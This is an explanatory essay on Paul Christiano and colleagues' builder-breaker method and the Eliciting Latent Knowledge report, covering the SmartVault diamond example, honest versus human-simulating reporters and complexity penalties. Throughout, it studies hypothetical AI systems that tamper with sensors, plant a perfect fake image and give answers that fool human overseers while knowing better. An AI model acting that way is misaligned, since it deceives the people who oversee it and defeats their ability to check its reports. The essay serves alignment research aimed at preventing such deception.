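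The reader pointed out that a loose standard of plausibility would move Christiano towards the fourth attitude and a strict one towards the second. Christiano replied that he doesn't see the third and fourth as very different, and that nobody needs to draw a firm line. The best remaining failure story can become less plausible over time, and the goal is to make it obviously completely implausible. This is a reasonable way to measure progress, but a breaker with a borderline story still has to decide whether the builder should start again.

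### Sorting the stories

The model that says "banana" has a perfect score on any training data collected before 2022, so worst-case analysis over all models that fit the data would have to include it. Without some restriction on which models to consider, no strategy that relies on training examples could pass, because some model always fits the examples and does something absurd elsewhere.

As forms of regularisation, Christiano and colleagues mention early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted every quirk of the data, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They don't spell out why these would remove such a model, but the argument probably runs as follows. The banana model consists of the good model plus an exception, so, roughly:

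complexity(banana model) ≈ complexity(good model) + complexity(exception)

A model that behaves well except in some special case contains the good model plus an exception, so a penalty on complexity favours the good model, however complicated it is. This reasoning doesn't rule out a model that answers as a human observer would, because that model doesn't contain the honest one and can be simpler. The argument also covers only exceptions that training has no reason to learn, and someone could still plant one on purpose.

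The table sorts this and other cases by what happens to them in Christiano's method.

| Story | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers correctly unless the year is 2022, then says "banana" | Excluded | Realistic regularisation should remove a pointless exception |
| The model is too weak to understand roughly what people want | Excluded | The method is meant for capable models |
| The AI simulates every atom in a world that includes its own computer | Excluded | The story contradicts itself |
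| People label some training examples wrongly and the model copies their mistakes | Set aside for now | It is plausible, but the problem exists even with perfect labels |
| The model gives a doubtful answer to a question that has no clear answer | Set aside for now | Breakers can already find clear failures |
| The model predicts the future by clean inference in a Bayes net | Admitted | It is unrealistic, but nothing in logic or physics forbids it |
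| Misaligned AIs win influence with plans that people and their aligned AIs cannot copy | Excluded only by an added assumption | Nothing known rules it out |

The two stories set aside in the table are still plausible. Label errors are almost certain in practice, and they matter a great deal. If the people labelling the data make a systematic mistake, a reporter that imitates them will copy it and get a lower loss than an honest one, so gradient descent tends to favor the imitator. Christiano and colleagues note that some writers see this as the main obstacle, but postpone it because they see many promising ways to reduce errors and because training could produce the imitator even with perfect labels. They also expect a method that works with perfect labels to tolerate a small number of mistakes.

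One of their ideas is to penalise an answer only when a person judges it unambiguously worse than an alternative, so that arbitrary choices of phrasing don't count against an honest reporter. Another is to train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, and to use only the examples about which people remain confident. They suggest a confidence level of one error in a billion, or whatever the method turns out to need, and say this does not seem extraordinary with a critic's help. It seems demanding for judgements about complicated events. They also concede that a sophisticated enough AI might be able to make a person doubt anything, so the critic would have to be trustworthy.

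The criterion excludes stories that depend on borderline questions, where people disagree or have no view about the right answer. In the ELK report's main example, an AI guards a diamond. A breaker can use a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake, but should avoid one who replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years, since it's unclear whether that counts as theft. Christiano and colleagues also wouldn't accept a story in which people who believe that bad air causes flu ask an AI that knows about viruses whether bad air was present, because those people's idea of bad air isn't good enough for the question to have an unambiguous answer.

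Whether a failure story counts depends more on the question than on how strange the situation is. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain control what he says. Alice asks him for a random number and he says 7. People have no explanation for that choice beyond chance, so an AI that calls it chance has not failed. Then Alice asks him for the capital of France, and the machines make him say Paris. If the AI says Bob gave this answer because he learned it at school, it is unambiguously wrong, and the breaker has a legitimate counterexample.

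An AI's honest answers to clear questions may also be enough to keep people safe while they work out the difficult ones for themselves. Christiano and colleagues argue that if it has become ambiguous whether people are alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong.

If a strategy fails on clear questions with perfect labels, researchers can reject it without returning to the failure stories they set aside, because it has already failed in a plausible case. They would still have to test any surviving strategy against those stories. Setting them aside had little downside in 2021, because every strategy in the ELK report fails even without them.

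### Excluding a story by assumption

If a story contradicts nothing that anyone knows and Christiano can't find an algorithm that handles it, he may add an assumption about the world that he thinks makes alignment possible, and exclude the stories that violate it.

Computer scientists often show that an algorithm is correct on inputs that meet a stated condition. The cable-counting algorithm is wrong on some networks, but it is right on every network in which any two computers have either a direct cable or a neighbour in common. Let d be the smallest number of cables attached to any computer, and suppose the network splits into two parts joined by fewer than d cables. A part with d computers or fewer would have at least d cables leaving it, because its computers can't use up enough of their cables on each other. So both parts have more than d computers. Since fewer than d cables cross between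 them, each part has a computer with no cable to the other side, and those two computers have no direct cable and no neighbour in common. The bad network violates the condition because some pairs of computers in different groups are three cables apart. Anyone who wants to use the algorithm can check whether their network meets the condition.

In the earlier notation, an added assumption A gives:

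∀w: (consistent(w, K) ∧ A(w)) → good(T, w)

The symbol ∧ means "and". K contains things people already believe. People may only hope that A is true, and if A is false, the strategy could fail even though it passed.

Christiano's example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which he had discussed two years earlier in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name refers to an argument about games, in which one player does at least as well as the other by copying the other's plan. For AI, the assumption is that a good plan for shaping the long-term future can be turned into a plan for gaining flexible influence, which people can decide how to use later. So if a misaligned AI could use some plan to gain power, people with an equally capable aligned AI could use a version of it to keep up.

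Christiano and colleagues make two closely related assumptions when they sketch how honest answers could guide a powerful AI. One is that it is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy while their AI gathers influence on their behalf. The other is that people can accept a future in which AIs take care of the basics and mostly wait for humans to work out what else they want.

Without an assumption like this, a breaker could tell a story that defeats almost any proposal. Suppose a training strategy produces an AI that does what people want and is as capable as an unaligned one, but someone else deploys an AI with a simple goal. Progress towards a simple goal is easier to check, and the second AI doesn't have to keep people alive so that they can decide how to use what it gains. It ends up with most of the influence, and people lose control of the future. Improving the first AI's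 training would not obviously help, because that training worked.

Christiano wants such assumptions stated because people can then examine them separately. One of several critics of the strategy-stealing assumption uses a small game to show how it can fail. Two players, A and B, start with equal power. A values its own victory at 3 and B's victory at 2, while B values its own victory at 3 and A's at 0. Both value mutual destruction at 0. A moves first. Each player can pass, surrender, or press a button that ends the game, with a 60 percent chance that the player who pressed it wins and a 40 percent chance of mutual destruction. If both pass, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

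The way to solve the game is to start with the last move. If A passes, B gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average from pressing and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from passing, so B presses. A therefore compares three options:

- Press: 0.6 × 3 = 1.8
- Pass, after which B presses: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2
- Surrender: 2

A surrenders, and B wins everything from an equal start. A could have copied B's plan by pressing the button, but A cares more than B about avoiding destruction, so the same plan is worth less to A than giving up. The copying argument works in games where one side's gain is always the other's loss, which isn't true here. The critic chose the payoffs to make the point, so the game doesn't show how often the assumption would fail in reality. But a builder who relies on the assumption would still need to address threats from an AI that minds destruction less than people do.

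Experiments can check some other assumptions more directly. Christiano expects most alignment schemes to depend on a few measurable facts, such as whether models can learn some aspects of human preferences easily enough. He thinks such claims are unusually easy to test, because if 2021 models can do a task, later ones probably can too.

Builders can easily abuse this way of excluding stories. A builder could assume that training never produces a deceptive model, which would exclude every story about deception without solving the problem. Christiano's rule that builders must name and defend their assumptions gives some protection. But his method has no formal limit on how much an assumption can take for granted, so that is also a matter of judgement.

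### When nobody can find a story

One reader of Christiano's account said he realised only partway through that Christiano wants a strategy for which nobody can think of a plausible failure, not one for which no plausible failure exists. He doubted that the method would be as quick as Christiano hoped, because a strategy has to work in every plausible scenario, and he guessed that showing this would require the slow work of understanding how the algorithm behaves. He also worried that solutions to toy cases would fail on practical ones.

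Christiano answered that researchers can work quickly until they have an algorithm for which it is hard to think of a failure story, and can use toy cases until they have one that works in all of them. He thought both milestones were a long way off. How close such an algorithm would be to working in reality is an open question, but he suspected it would have the right basic shape, especially if the people looking for failures were skilled.

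He felt that the difference between "no story we can think of" and "no story" isn't important until researchers can't think of a failure story. At that point, he said, "the game kind of flips around", and they try to give a good explanation of why nobody could tell one, which may provide a strong argument for safety. If it doesn't, they keep looking for either a failure story or a better explanation, and they should start to put more weight on applied work. The reader had quoted similar advice from Nancy Lynch, a distributed computing theorist, who alternates between trying to prove a task impossible and trying to find an algorithm for it.

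In the notation above, this is an attempt to generalize from the stories in F to every world consistent with K. There is an argument for doing so with the slower cable algorithm: any split separates the chosen computer from some other computer, so no network can make the algorithm fail. An alignment researcher would need a comparable reason why no failure can occur, and a long list of failed attempts to find a failure is not such a reason.

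Failed attempts to find a failure story are still evidence that none exists, and the evidence is stronger when the breakers are better. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a strategy has a plausible failure, and breakers would find an existing failure 90 percent of the time. If they search and find nothing, the chance that a failure exists falls to about 9 percent, since 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 0.09. If they would find it half the time, the chance falls only to 33 percent. Nobody knows how often breakers find the failures that exist in alignment strategies. Breakers found a story against every strategy in the ELK report, so those rounds contain no example of a strategy that passed and later turned out to be flawed.

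Even a proof would leave some doubt, because a proof is about a formal model and the real system may differ from it. A reader asked Christiano why the record of this gap in cryptography did not make him more pessimistic about alignment. He said he wasn't sure, and that he might become more pessimistic if he went through cases where people's analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. But in his experience theorists can usually describe attacks that a security proof doesn't cover, and quite quickly. He thinks practical systems stay vulnerable mostly because people don't care enough about security to address those attacks.

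Before anyone used an algorithm where failure would be catastrophic, he would therefore want proofs of the key properties that can be proved, and demonstrations of how the system could fail if a key claim were wrong. He would also want researchers to change the training procedure in the ways that seem worst while still satisfying the safety argument, and then test the resulting models extensively.

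## The first ELK counterexample

Christiano and colleagues open the game with a building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. It has a camera, many other sensors and a great many actuators (doors, locks and other devices that a computer can move). The owner doesn't know how to combine these to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them. As in Christiano's human-feedback story, the danger is that the AI will fake its own footage. Here, though, the breaker attacks a proposed remedy, which is to ask the AI what is really happening.

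### The vault and its predictor

The AI's main part is a predictor. Given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, it predicts what the camera will record next. The AI then searches for the actions whose predicted footage people would rate highest, as the human-feedback AI did.

People can understand some plans directly, such as shutting a door when someone approaches. Other plans may involve thousands of actuator commands, and people can judge those only by the camera footage. A plan that keeps the thief out will look good, but so will one that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake or puts a picture of it in front of the camera.

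The owner could install more cameras and have them watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it. It may stop working once the AI's plans become sophisticated enough, and the owner would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it. Sending someone to look inside could fail too, since in their worst case the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report. The owner could also refuse to use an AI whose plans nobody understands, but if such AIs work very well, someone else will probably use one.

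The proposed remedy is to use what the predictor knows about tampering. If it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has taken the real one, it has almost certainly taken account of whatever makes the footage wrong. In that sense it knows about the tampering, although the footage doesn't reveal it. If people could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get an answer based on this knowledge, they could reject the plan without understanding how it works.

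### Training on the easy questions

Christiano and colleagues picture a predictor that first infers what is happening, then generates video from the result. The reporter is a second output that branches off after the first step, so it can use everything the predictor has inferred. In a more detailed version, the predictor summarises what will happen as a list of numbers, z. One network turns z into video, and the reporter takes z and a question as input and outputs an answer. A real network need not separate these steps so clearly.

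Developers can't train the reporter on the hard cases, because people would often give the wrong answers. The baseline strategy therefore trains it only on questions people can answer with confidence. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can tell everything that happened from the footage and the list of actions. The AI sometimes tampers with the camera, but only in ways obvious to people. The builder hopes a reporter trained on these cases will also answer honestly when a stronger AI takes over.

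Christiano and colleagues find this hope plausible at first sight. The predictor already understands the situation, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer questions.

### The two reporters

The breaker's test case specifies that the predictor uses one Bayes net and that people answer questions using a different one.

In a Bayes net, arrows show which variables depend on which. A tiny net for the vault could have four variables. A is the plan, D is whether the diamond is in the vault, F is whether a perfect fake image covers the camera, and V is whether the footage shows a diamond. D and F depend on the plan, and V depends on D and F:

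P(D, F, V | A) = P(D | A) · P(F | A) · P(V | D, F)

The footage shows a diamond if the diamond is there or the fake is in place. Someone who sees the footage can work backwards to the probability that the diamond is there.

Suppose the plan is a long series of commands that no person can follow. People who know only that the vault usually works might give the diamond a 90 percent chance of staying and a perfect fake a 0.1 percent chance. Then they see a diamond on the screen:

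P(D | V) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.001) ≈ 0.9999

They are almost certain that the diamond is safe. The predictor understands what the commands do. It might give the diamond a 1 percent chance of staying and the fake a 99 percent chance. It too expects the footage to show a diamond, but its calculation comes out differently:

P(D | A, V) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.01

The reporter that the builder wants, the direct translator, gives the second answer. In this toy version it can read off D, because both nets contain that variable. In the ELK report, the two nets can have quite different variables. The human's net may have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor's net has a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. In that case the direct translator goes through the points,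 finds the diamond and picks the human description that fits.

Nobody has a general recipe for such translations, or a proof that they always exist. Christiano and colleagues have only the intuition that both nets predict well because each corresponds to reality in some way, and that the translator should chain the two correspondences. The breaker can still proceed, because they only need a case where the right translation is obvious.

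The bad reporter, the human simulator, uses almost none of what the predictor has inferred. It calculates what a person would conclude from seeing the plan, the earlier footage and the predicted footage. In the example, it reports 99.99 percent confidence that the diamond is safe.

Six scenarios show when the two reporters differ on whether the diamond is in the vault. The first four scenarios are in the training set.

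| Scenario | What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | Nobody comes | Yes | Yes |
| Failed robbery | The weak AI shuts a door on the thief | Yes | Yes |
| Open theft | The thief carries off the diamond on camera | No | No |
| Clumsy fake | The thief takes the diamond and the weak AI hangs a crooked photograph in front of the camera | No | No |
| Clever defence | The strong AI stops the thief in a way nobody can follow | Yes | Yes |
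| Perfect fake | The diamond goes and the strong AI gives the camera a flawless image | No | Yes |

Both reporters answer all four training questions correctly, so both have zero loss. The loss can't go any lower, so its gradient is also zero at both. If gradient descent reaches either reporter, more training on these examples will not move it towards the other.

Adding the perfect fake to the training set would make the problem worse, because the labellers would see a diamond and answer "yes", an error that favours the imitator. The builder would need labels from someone who knows what really happened, and tries to get them with the strategies in the later rounds.

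The human simulator also brings back the original problem. It gives the same answer for the clever defence and the perfect fake, so its answers provide no basis for selecting the real defence. If the fake is easier to find or looks slightly better on camera, the search will select the fake.

### How much of the story is plausible

The breaker's story contains one claim about how the predictor works and another about which reporter training finds. Christiano and colleagues say only that the second claim isn't obvious, but they give a reason to take the human simulator seriously. People labeled the data by watching videos, so a reporter that imitates them is, in a sense, reproducing the process that generated its training data.

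The builder may argue that training would favour the direct translator, but nothing in the baseline strategy makes that happen. The strategy relies on hoping that the model generalises this way, and the breaker has described another way to generalise that fits the data just as well. This half of the breaker's story is only a possibility that nobody can yet rule out.

The claim about the predictor needs more defending, because Christiano and colleagues concede that no real model will be one clean Bayes net. A real model might use rough heuristics, keep different models for different situations, make logical deductions, or train a small model of its own while running. They reply, as before, that a strategy must work in every case that logic and physics allow, however unlikely.

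Cotra applies the same reasoning to the people in the story. Answering a question under ARC's announcement of the report, she granted that humans don't reason with Bayes nets, but said that if the beings whose values we wanted to preserve did, we wouldn't want alignment to fail in their world.

Another reader doubted that training could produce such a predictor. Gradient descent makes small, continuous changes, whereas the layout of a Bayes net is a set of yes-or-no choices about which variables to connect. A builder can legitimately raise this kind of objection, because it claims that the story contradicts something known about training. Christiano answered that the developers in the story train an ordinary neural network, whose internal computation amounts to or approximates inference in a Bayes net. He didn't consider this particularly realistic either, but thought that if ELK fails in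 such a simple case, it will probably fail in messier ones.

A third exchange concerned whether the Bayes net is the worst case. If it isn't, a strategy that works for it might still fail elsewhere. Cotra replied that the game covers this over several rounds. The builder can't dismiss the case as unrealistic, but a strategy that works for it wins only that round, and the breaker can add complications in a later round that defeat it. Christiano thought it very plausible that a later counterexample would work only for people who don't reason with Bayes nets.

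### Whether a messier AI would be easier

If the messiness of realistic predictors made honest reporters easier to train, the Bayes net test case would rule out strategies that work in practice. Christiano and colleagues suspect that messiness would make the problem harder. They also found similar counterexamples to all the other simple test cases they tried, including one where the predictor represents the world as a collection of sentences and applies logical operations to produce new ones. They find it odd to suppose that a reporter could work for realistic predictors and fail for a Bayes net, since nothing about a Bayes net forces a reporter to lie.

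That last argument is weaker than it looks. The breaker claims only that training might select a reporter that lies, and a strategy could depend on some feature of real networks that leads training to select an honest one.

The case about messiness is stronger, at least for the predictor. A messy predictor might represent the diamond in several ways, and the direct translator would have to handle all of them. The human simulator needs only the predicted footage, which every predictor produces. So a messier predictor makes honest reporting harder without making human simulation harder.

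The complexity of real human judgement could have the opposite effect. In the toy example, the human simulator has to copy one line of arithmetic. A real person judges a strange video using a lifetime of experience, so a reporter that imitates that judgement would be far more complicated. If training favours simple reporters, the Bayes net makes the human simulator look easier to learn than it would be. But Christiano and colleagues point out that a real predictor already needs a good model of human behaviour. The reporter could probably reuse that model, which would remove much of the extra complexity.

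A real predictor might also think in much the same concepts as people, in which case direct translation would be little more than looking up the answer. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes this as possible for large language models, whose internal workings are partly recognisable, but says it is equally possible that these models do some of their thinking in alien ways and will become harder to understand as they pass human ability. If a builder could show that every capable predictor must share our concepts, the breaker's net would contradict that result and no longer be plausible, but nobody could show this in 2021.

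### Three conditions on a counterexample

Even a plausible story doesn't count against an ELK strategy unless the reporter gives a bad answer "despite knowing better". Christiano and colleagues divide this into three conditions:

- **The model understands the question.** It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what their words mean.
- **The answer is unambiguously wrong.** The question should usually concern something concrete that people can easily understand, and borderline cases such as the atom-by-atom theft don't count.
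- **The model knows that the answer is wrong.** The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event occurred.

The perfect fake meets all three conditions. A model that can predict what people say about diamonds and rooms understands the question, the diamond is clearly gone, and the predictor can predict the flawless image only because it has accounted for the fake.

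These three conditions restrict the breaker by helping to settle whether a story breaks the strategy, whereas plausible(S), in the notation used earlier, is about whether the story could happen. Suppose a thief makes a replica so good that it fools the predictor too, and the reporter says the diamond is safe. This could easily happen, perhaps more easily than the perfect fake, but it isn't a counterexample, because the model had no knowledge of the theft to report. The same goes for a predictor that has learned only from footage and doesn't know what the word "diamond" means.

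The condition about knowledge is the hardest to make precise. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge formally, but they list signs that together make a strong case that a model knows something. For example, some feature of the model's computation should reliably track the fact in question, and the model should achieve a lower loss because of it. In the vault example, that feature is whatever the predictor uses to represent the fake. A builder can accept that a story has all the signs and still argue that the model didn't really know, so people have to judge. Christiano and colleagues tolerate this because every strategy they had examined failed in cases where the judgement was clear.

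### Narrow elicitation

Christiano and colleagues call this limited version of the problem "narrow". It requires the AI to honestly answer questions that already make sense to people and have a clear answer, but not to teach people new concepts. Cotra told a reader that the thief's method can be far beyond human understanding, as long as people can understand that the diamond is no longer in the room.

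The main question is why things look normal. Suppose someone replaces a chair with an identical one at 7:05. A person who looks at 7:06 assumes that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. An AI that confirms this is unambiguously wrong, since the chair looks the same only because someone chose a matching replacement. Similarly, if kidnappers replace a person with a double, the AI need not explain how they did it, and could even attribute the resemblance to chance. But it must not say that this is the same person going about an ordinary day.

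Asking this way can avoid some difficult definitions. If an AI builds a strawberry from scratch, people may disagree about whether it counts as a strawberry. They can instead ask whether it came from a strawberry plant, whether that plant grew from the seed of another, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

One reader who commented on ARC's announcement worried that this relies too much on facts being independent of how people think. The reader argued that whether something is "the same diamond" depends partly on how people think about diamonds, and that an AI searching through many plans might find the cases where those details matter. Christiano, replying to a different reader, said that ARC had no precise definition of "no ambiguity". He argued that clear cases are still easy to construct, including ones where the diamond is plainly gone but people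 could do nothing to discover this. He allowed that precise definitions might help find a solution, even if breakers don't need them to reject the current proposals.

Narrowness also rules out some stories that are plausible and disastrous. For example, someone who wants the world full of paperclips might carefully pick a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. The viewer can never see that anything has gone wrong, so there is no clear question that an honest AI would have to answer with a warning. A breaker therefore can't use this story against an ELK strategy. Christiano and colleagues hope to deal with it separately, by having the AI compare the futures that would follow from the many advertisements the person might have seen. In nearly all of those futures the person thinks the paperclip plan is bad, which is evidence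 against the single future where they embrace it. Christiano and colleagues call this their current best guess, and say it needs much more work before anyone can tell whether it is viable.

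## The later ELK rounds and the plausibility claim behind each

The baseline strategy failed because the human simulator did as well in training as the direct translator. The builder can respond by collecting training questions that the human simulator gets wrong, or by keeping the same questions and adding a penalty that is larger for the human simulator than for the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues try three strategies that improve the data and five that add a penalty. The breaker wins all eight rounds, but the strength of the evidence varies greatly from round to round.

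### Labels from people who know more

In the baseline, the people labelling the data knew only what the footage and the list of actions showed them. The builder next proposes that a trusted person operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then answer the questions. An operator who has hacked the camera and removed the diamond will say so, even if every onlooker would say the diamond is safe.

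Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around flaw 9. An observer with the same knowledge thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that the footage is real. If people thought of three flaws at random, an observer would think of the right one 3 percent of the time. A reporter that copies such observers would get many training questions wrong.

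The breaker replies with a more thorough bad reporter, which still uses only human knowledge but checks for all hundred flaws. Perfect inference from human knowledge would take far too much computation, so this reporter does the best inference it can. If the predictor correctly expects normal footage after the operator's attack, it must have found the flaw the operator used, and a reporter that is as good at inference will find it too. If the predictor misses the flaw, the direct translator also gets the question wrong. So the training data still doesn't distinguish the bad reporter from the direct translator.

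A reporter that has only human concepts will miss tampering that depends on something people don't know, however carefully it checks. In the breaker's example, the AI exploits a fact about transistors that lets innocent-looking operations corrupt the computer's memory.

Christiano and colleagues note that the bad reporter predicts what the operator would say, but no human operator could have planned this attack. The operator might have stumbled on it by luck, in which case they would be fooled too and would say that the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues concede that luck isn't really the most likely explanation for such an elaborate attack. They still think it very plausible that the reporter would generalise this way, since it would never have met anything so improbable in training. They add that a more likely explanation might be worse, for example that someone has assassinated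 the operator and a smarter AI is now choosing the actions.

If the trouble is that people don't know enough, AI assistants could teach them more. The builder wants AI to speed up "doing science", which Christiano and colleagues use to mean everything people do to improve their understanding, from reading books to running experiments. The assistants might be misaligned, and several proposals try to prevent that by training AIs only on tasks that people can break into smaller and smaller parts, until a person can check the smallest ones directly. One is debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge. These proposals have many unsolved problems, but Christiano and colleagues assume that they all work and that the assistants honestly share whatever they find out. If the strategy fails even then, it will fail however the builder trains the assistants.

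An operator with this help can carry out attacks that no unaided person could have thought of, so a reporter limited to the original human knowledge now gets some training questions wrong. The breaker answers that gradient descent may learn some things more efficiently than science can. Scientists update their understanding in ways they can follow, while gradient descent adjusts parameters without anyone needing to follow the changes, so there is no particular reason to expect the two to acquire the same knowledge equally efficiently. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. They think a more powerful version could well take much less compute to train than a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

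In that case, the assistants would need far more computation to teach people everything the vault's AI knows than it took to train that AI. The bad reporter reasons with the best understanding people could reach with the computation allowed. It passes every test that people and their assistants can set, but fails when the AI tampers with the camera in a way that this understanding doesn't cover.

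This story depends on the requirement that a solution be competitive. A developer willing to pay three times as much for a safe AI could keep the strategy if science costs only twice as much as gradient descent. The breaker's claim is therefore about how much more science costs, which nobody has measured. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues say only that the claim "superficially looks plausible", and it survives only because the builder can't refute it.

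The builder's third attempt to improve the labels is to let people adopt what gradient descent finds. This uses imitative generalization, which Christiano had tested with his story about simulated atoms. Gradient descent searches for the best change to the human Bayes net, using up to as much computation as training the unaligned AI would have taken. The operator then uses the improved net to run the vault and label the footage. The builder hopes the search will add facts about transistors and leave concepts such as "diamond" and "robber" alone.

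The breaker answers, much as in the atom story, that the best net may not contain those concepts at all, or may keep their names but change what they refer to, which is worse if nobody notices. It is then unclear how people could use the net to label anything except the video.

### How likely is an ontology mismatch?

Here, an ontology is the set of concepts a person or an AI uses to describe the world. Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching the AI's ontology to ours "ontology identification", and all their later strategies are attempts to solve it. The plausibility of the breaker's story depends on the kind of mismatch it describes.

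The easiest mismatch to picture is a difference over physics. People might think in terms of solid objects and fluids while the AI thinks in terms of atoms, or people might use today's particle physics while the AI thinks in terms of vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues find this useful as a mental picture and a source of simple examples, but they don't think it is very likely. They add that if it did occur, science would have an unusually good chance of beating gradient descent, because scientists can track how the new structures give rise to the old ones. A suitable regularizer would probably also pick out the right translation fairly easily.

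The clearest example of the breaker's third story is a world in which the second story may be false. If science can discover atoms more efficiently than gradient descent can, AI assistants could teach the operator about atoms within the budget, and the builder could go back to that strategy. The rules allow this, because each strategy needs only one counterexample. But a builder who combined the two strategies could reasonably ask for a different example.

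Another kind of mismatch involves concepts at a higher level than ours. An AI might predict the distant future from alien principles about how ideas spread through societies, without referring to what individuals believe or want. A reporter could translate these principles into claims about individuals. But the AI would also be good at predicting what individuals say, so training might instead find a reporter that repeats those predictions.

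Christiano and colleagues worry most by far about messy mismatches, in which the AI's thinking isn't made up of anything people would recognise as abstractions. The AI might mix beliefs about the world with habits about how to think, or reason directly from a tangle of correlations with no hierarchy. They also consider it plausible that AIs will think in familiar concepts, and say they don't know enough to be confident either way. Under their criterion, the pessimistic story is enough to rule out the strategy, even though the opposite is also plausible.

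If the builder asks for more detail, the breaker can supply it for the physics mismatch, which Christiano and colleagues think unlikely. But they find the messy mismatch hard to describe because people lack the language for it. Christiano usually answers that a simple example can stand in for a messy one. That answer is weaker here because the simple example has good prospects for science and an easily recognised translation, which the messy one may lack.

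The builder still has a response, because people may be able to understand a net that they could never have discovered. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens simulating our universe hand us the code, a computer that can run it, and the program that turns the result into video. Finding the simulation's rules by ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. But if we could watch ourselves walking around in the simulation and look at the code as it ran, we might match the two in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once we found it.

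Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on that "might". They want a procedure by which people would recognise the right match for any net the breaker proposes, even if nobody would have time to carry it out. They don't have one, so the builder needs a way to make training favour the direct translator when both reporters fit the data.

### A penalty on complexity

From here on, the builder changes what training minimises:

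total loss = loss on the questions + λ · penalty

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. With perfect labels, both reporters have zero loss on the questions, so training will end up with whichever has the smaller penalty.

The first penalty is on the reporter's complexity, roughly the number of parameters needed to specify it. The builder expects the direct translator to be simpler than the human simulator, because the translator only needs a way to find each human concept in the predictor, while the simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world.

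The breaker points out that the human simulator's complexity depends only on the human net, whereas the translator's can grow with the predictor's net. Suppose that the human simulator always takes 10 million parameters, and that the translator takes one parameter for every thousand variables in the predictor's net. With N for the number of variables, the two are equally complex when:

N / 1,000 = 10,000,000, so N = 10¹⁰

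| Variables in the predictor's net | Direct translator | Human simulator | Penalty favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 100,000 | 10 million | Direct translator |
| 10¹⁰ | 10 million | 10 million | Neither |
| 10¹² | 1 billion | 10 million | Human simulator |

The strategy would work on every predictor with up to ten billion variables but select the wrong reporter for larger ones. Increasing λ would not help, because it would scale both penalties by the same factor.

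The builder can raise the crossover by training a separate reporter for each kind of question, such as where the diamonds are. The human simulator still needs the whole human model, but the translator needs only the part that deals with diamonds. If that part is a hundredth of the full translator, the crossover rises to 10¹² variables. The builder could also use these narrow reporters to check a general one. But if the breaker can choose the size of the net, they can choose one above the new crossover.

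The crossover can also fall if the human simulator reuses the predictor's own model of how people behave. If the simulator then needed only 100,000 parameters of its own, the crossover for the full translator would fall to 10⁸ variables. Christiano and colleagues leave this possibility out of their main counterexamples. They think techniques for preventing such reuse would not stop a reporter from modelling people on its own, so they regard a reporter that builds its own model as the harder problem.

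The breaker needs the translator's complexity to keep growing until it passes the human simulator's. If the translator in this example stopped growing at 5 million parameters, the human simulator would never be the simpler of the two. Christiano and colleagues give the example of counting the people in a room. The translation is short if the predictor models the room as solid objects, and gets longer as the predictor moves to molecules, then atoms, then fields. They concede that this isn't particularly realistic, and that it can't go on forever because the physical world has only finite complexity. But they expect other mismatches to have a similar effect, and think it plausible that translation is already quite complex for existing neural networks.

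### The Game of Life version

Christiano and colleagues put the same comparison into code in the case they work out in most detail, a world based on Conway's Game of Life. People in that world recognise seven kinds of object. Five behave in definite ways, such as a still object of size four. The other two, "active" and "stable", are catch-all categories for patterns that people can't make sense of. People know, for example, that colliding objects become active and that an active region emits a small diagonal mover on 2 percent of steps.

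The predictor assigns probabilities to histories of every cell. To find the probability that a diagonal mover is at a certain place and time, the honest program adds up the probabilities of all histories that have exactly the right cells there. The human simulator reduces each history to the coarse counts that people can see, then works out what people would infer from them.

Which program is simpler depends on how fast the honest program's list of cell patterns grows compared with the human simulator's list of how objects behave. If an object has n cells, the honest program might need n parameters and the human simulator 1,000 × √n. At 10,000 cells, the honest program is ten times simpler (10,000 parameters against 100,000). The two are equal at a million cells, and at 100 million the human simulator is ten times simpler. So the breaker's argument can work even if the human simulator's complexity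 grows, as long as it grows more slowly than the honest program's.

Christiano and colleagues also assume that as objects get larger, the human simulator's computation time grows more slowly than the time needed to check an object cell by cell, which is proportional to its size. People observe larger objects more coarsely, so the difficulty of inferring objects from those observations grows slowly.

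A builder could object that a large pattern made of repeated parts has a much shorter description than a list of its cells. The breaker would then have to choose irregular objects and explain why people still find their behaviour simple. Even in this most detailed case, the result depends on assumed growth rates.

### Penalties on computation

The human simulator has to reason through the human net to answer even one question, whereas the direct translator may be able to look the answer up, so the builder tries penalising the time a reporter takes. At first the breaker's previous reply seems to work again. If the predictor's net has 10¹³ variables, almost any question might require looking at very many of them, and the time adds up even if each look is quick.

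Computation time differs from complexity in one way that helps the builder. The bad reporter that survived the human operator's tricks reasoned as hard as it could, so its work may also grow as the AI gets larger. The direct translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done, so its advantage might keep growing with the size of the AI.

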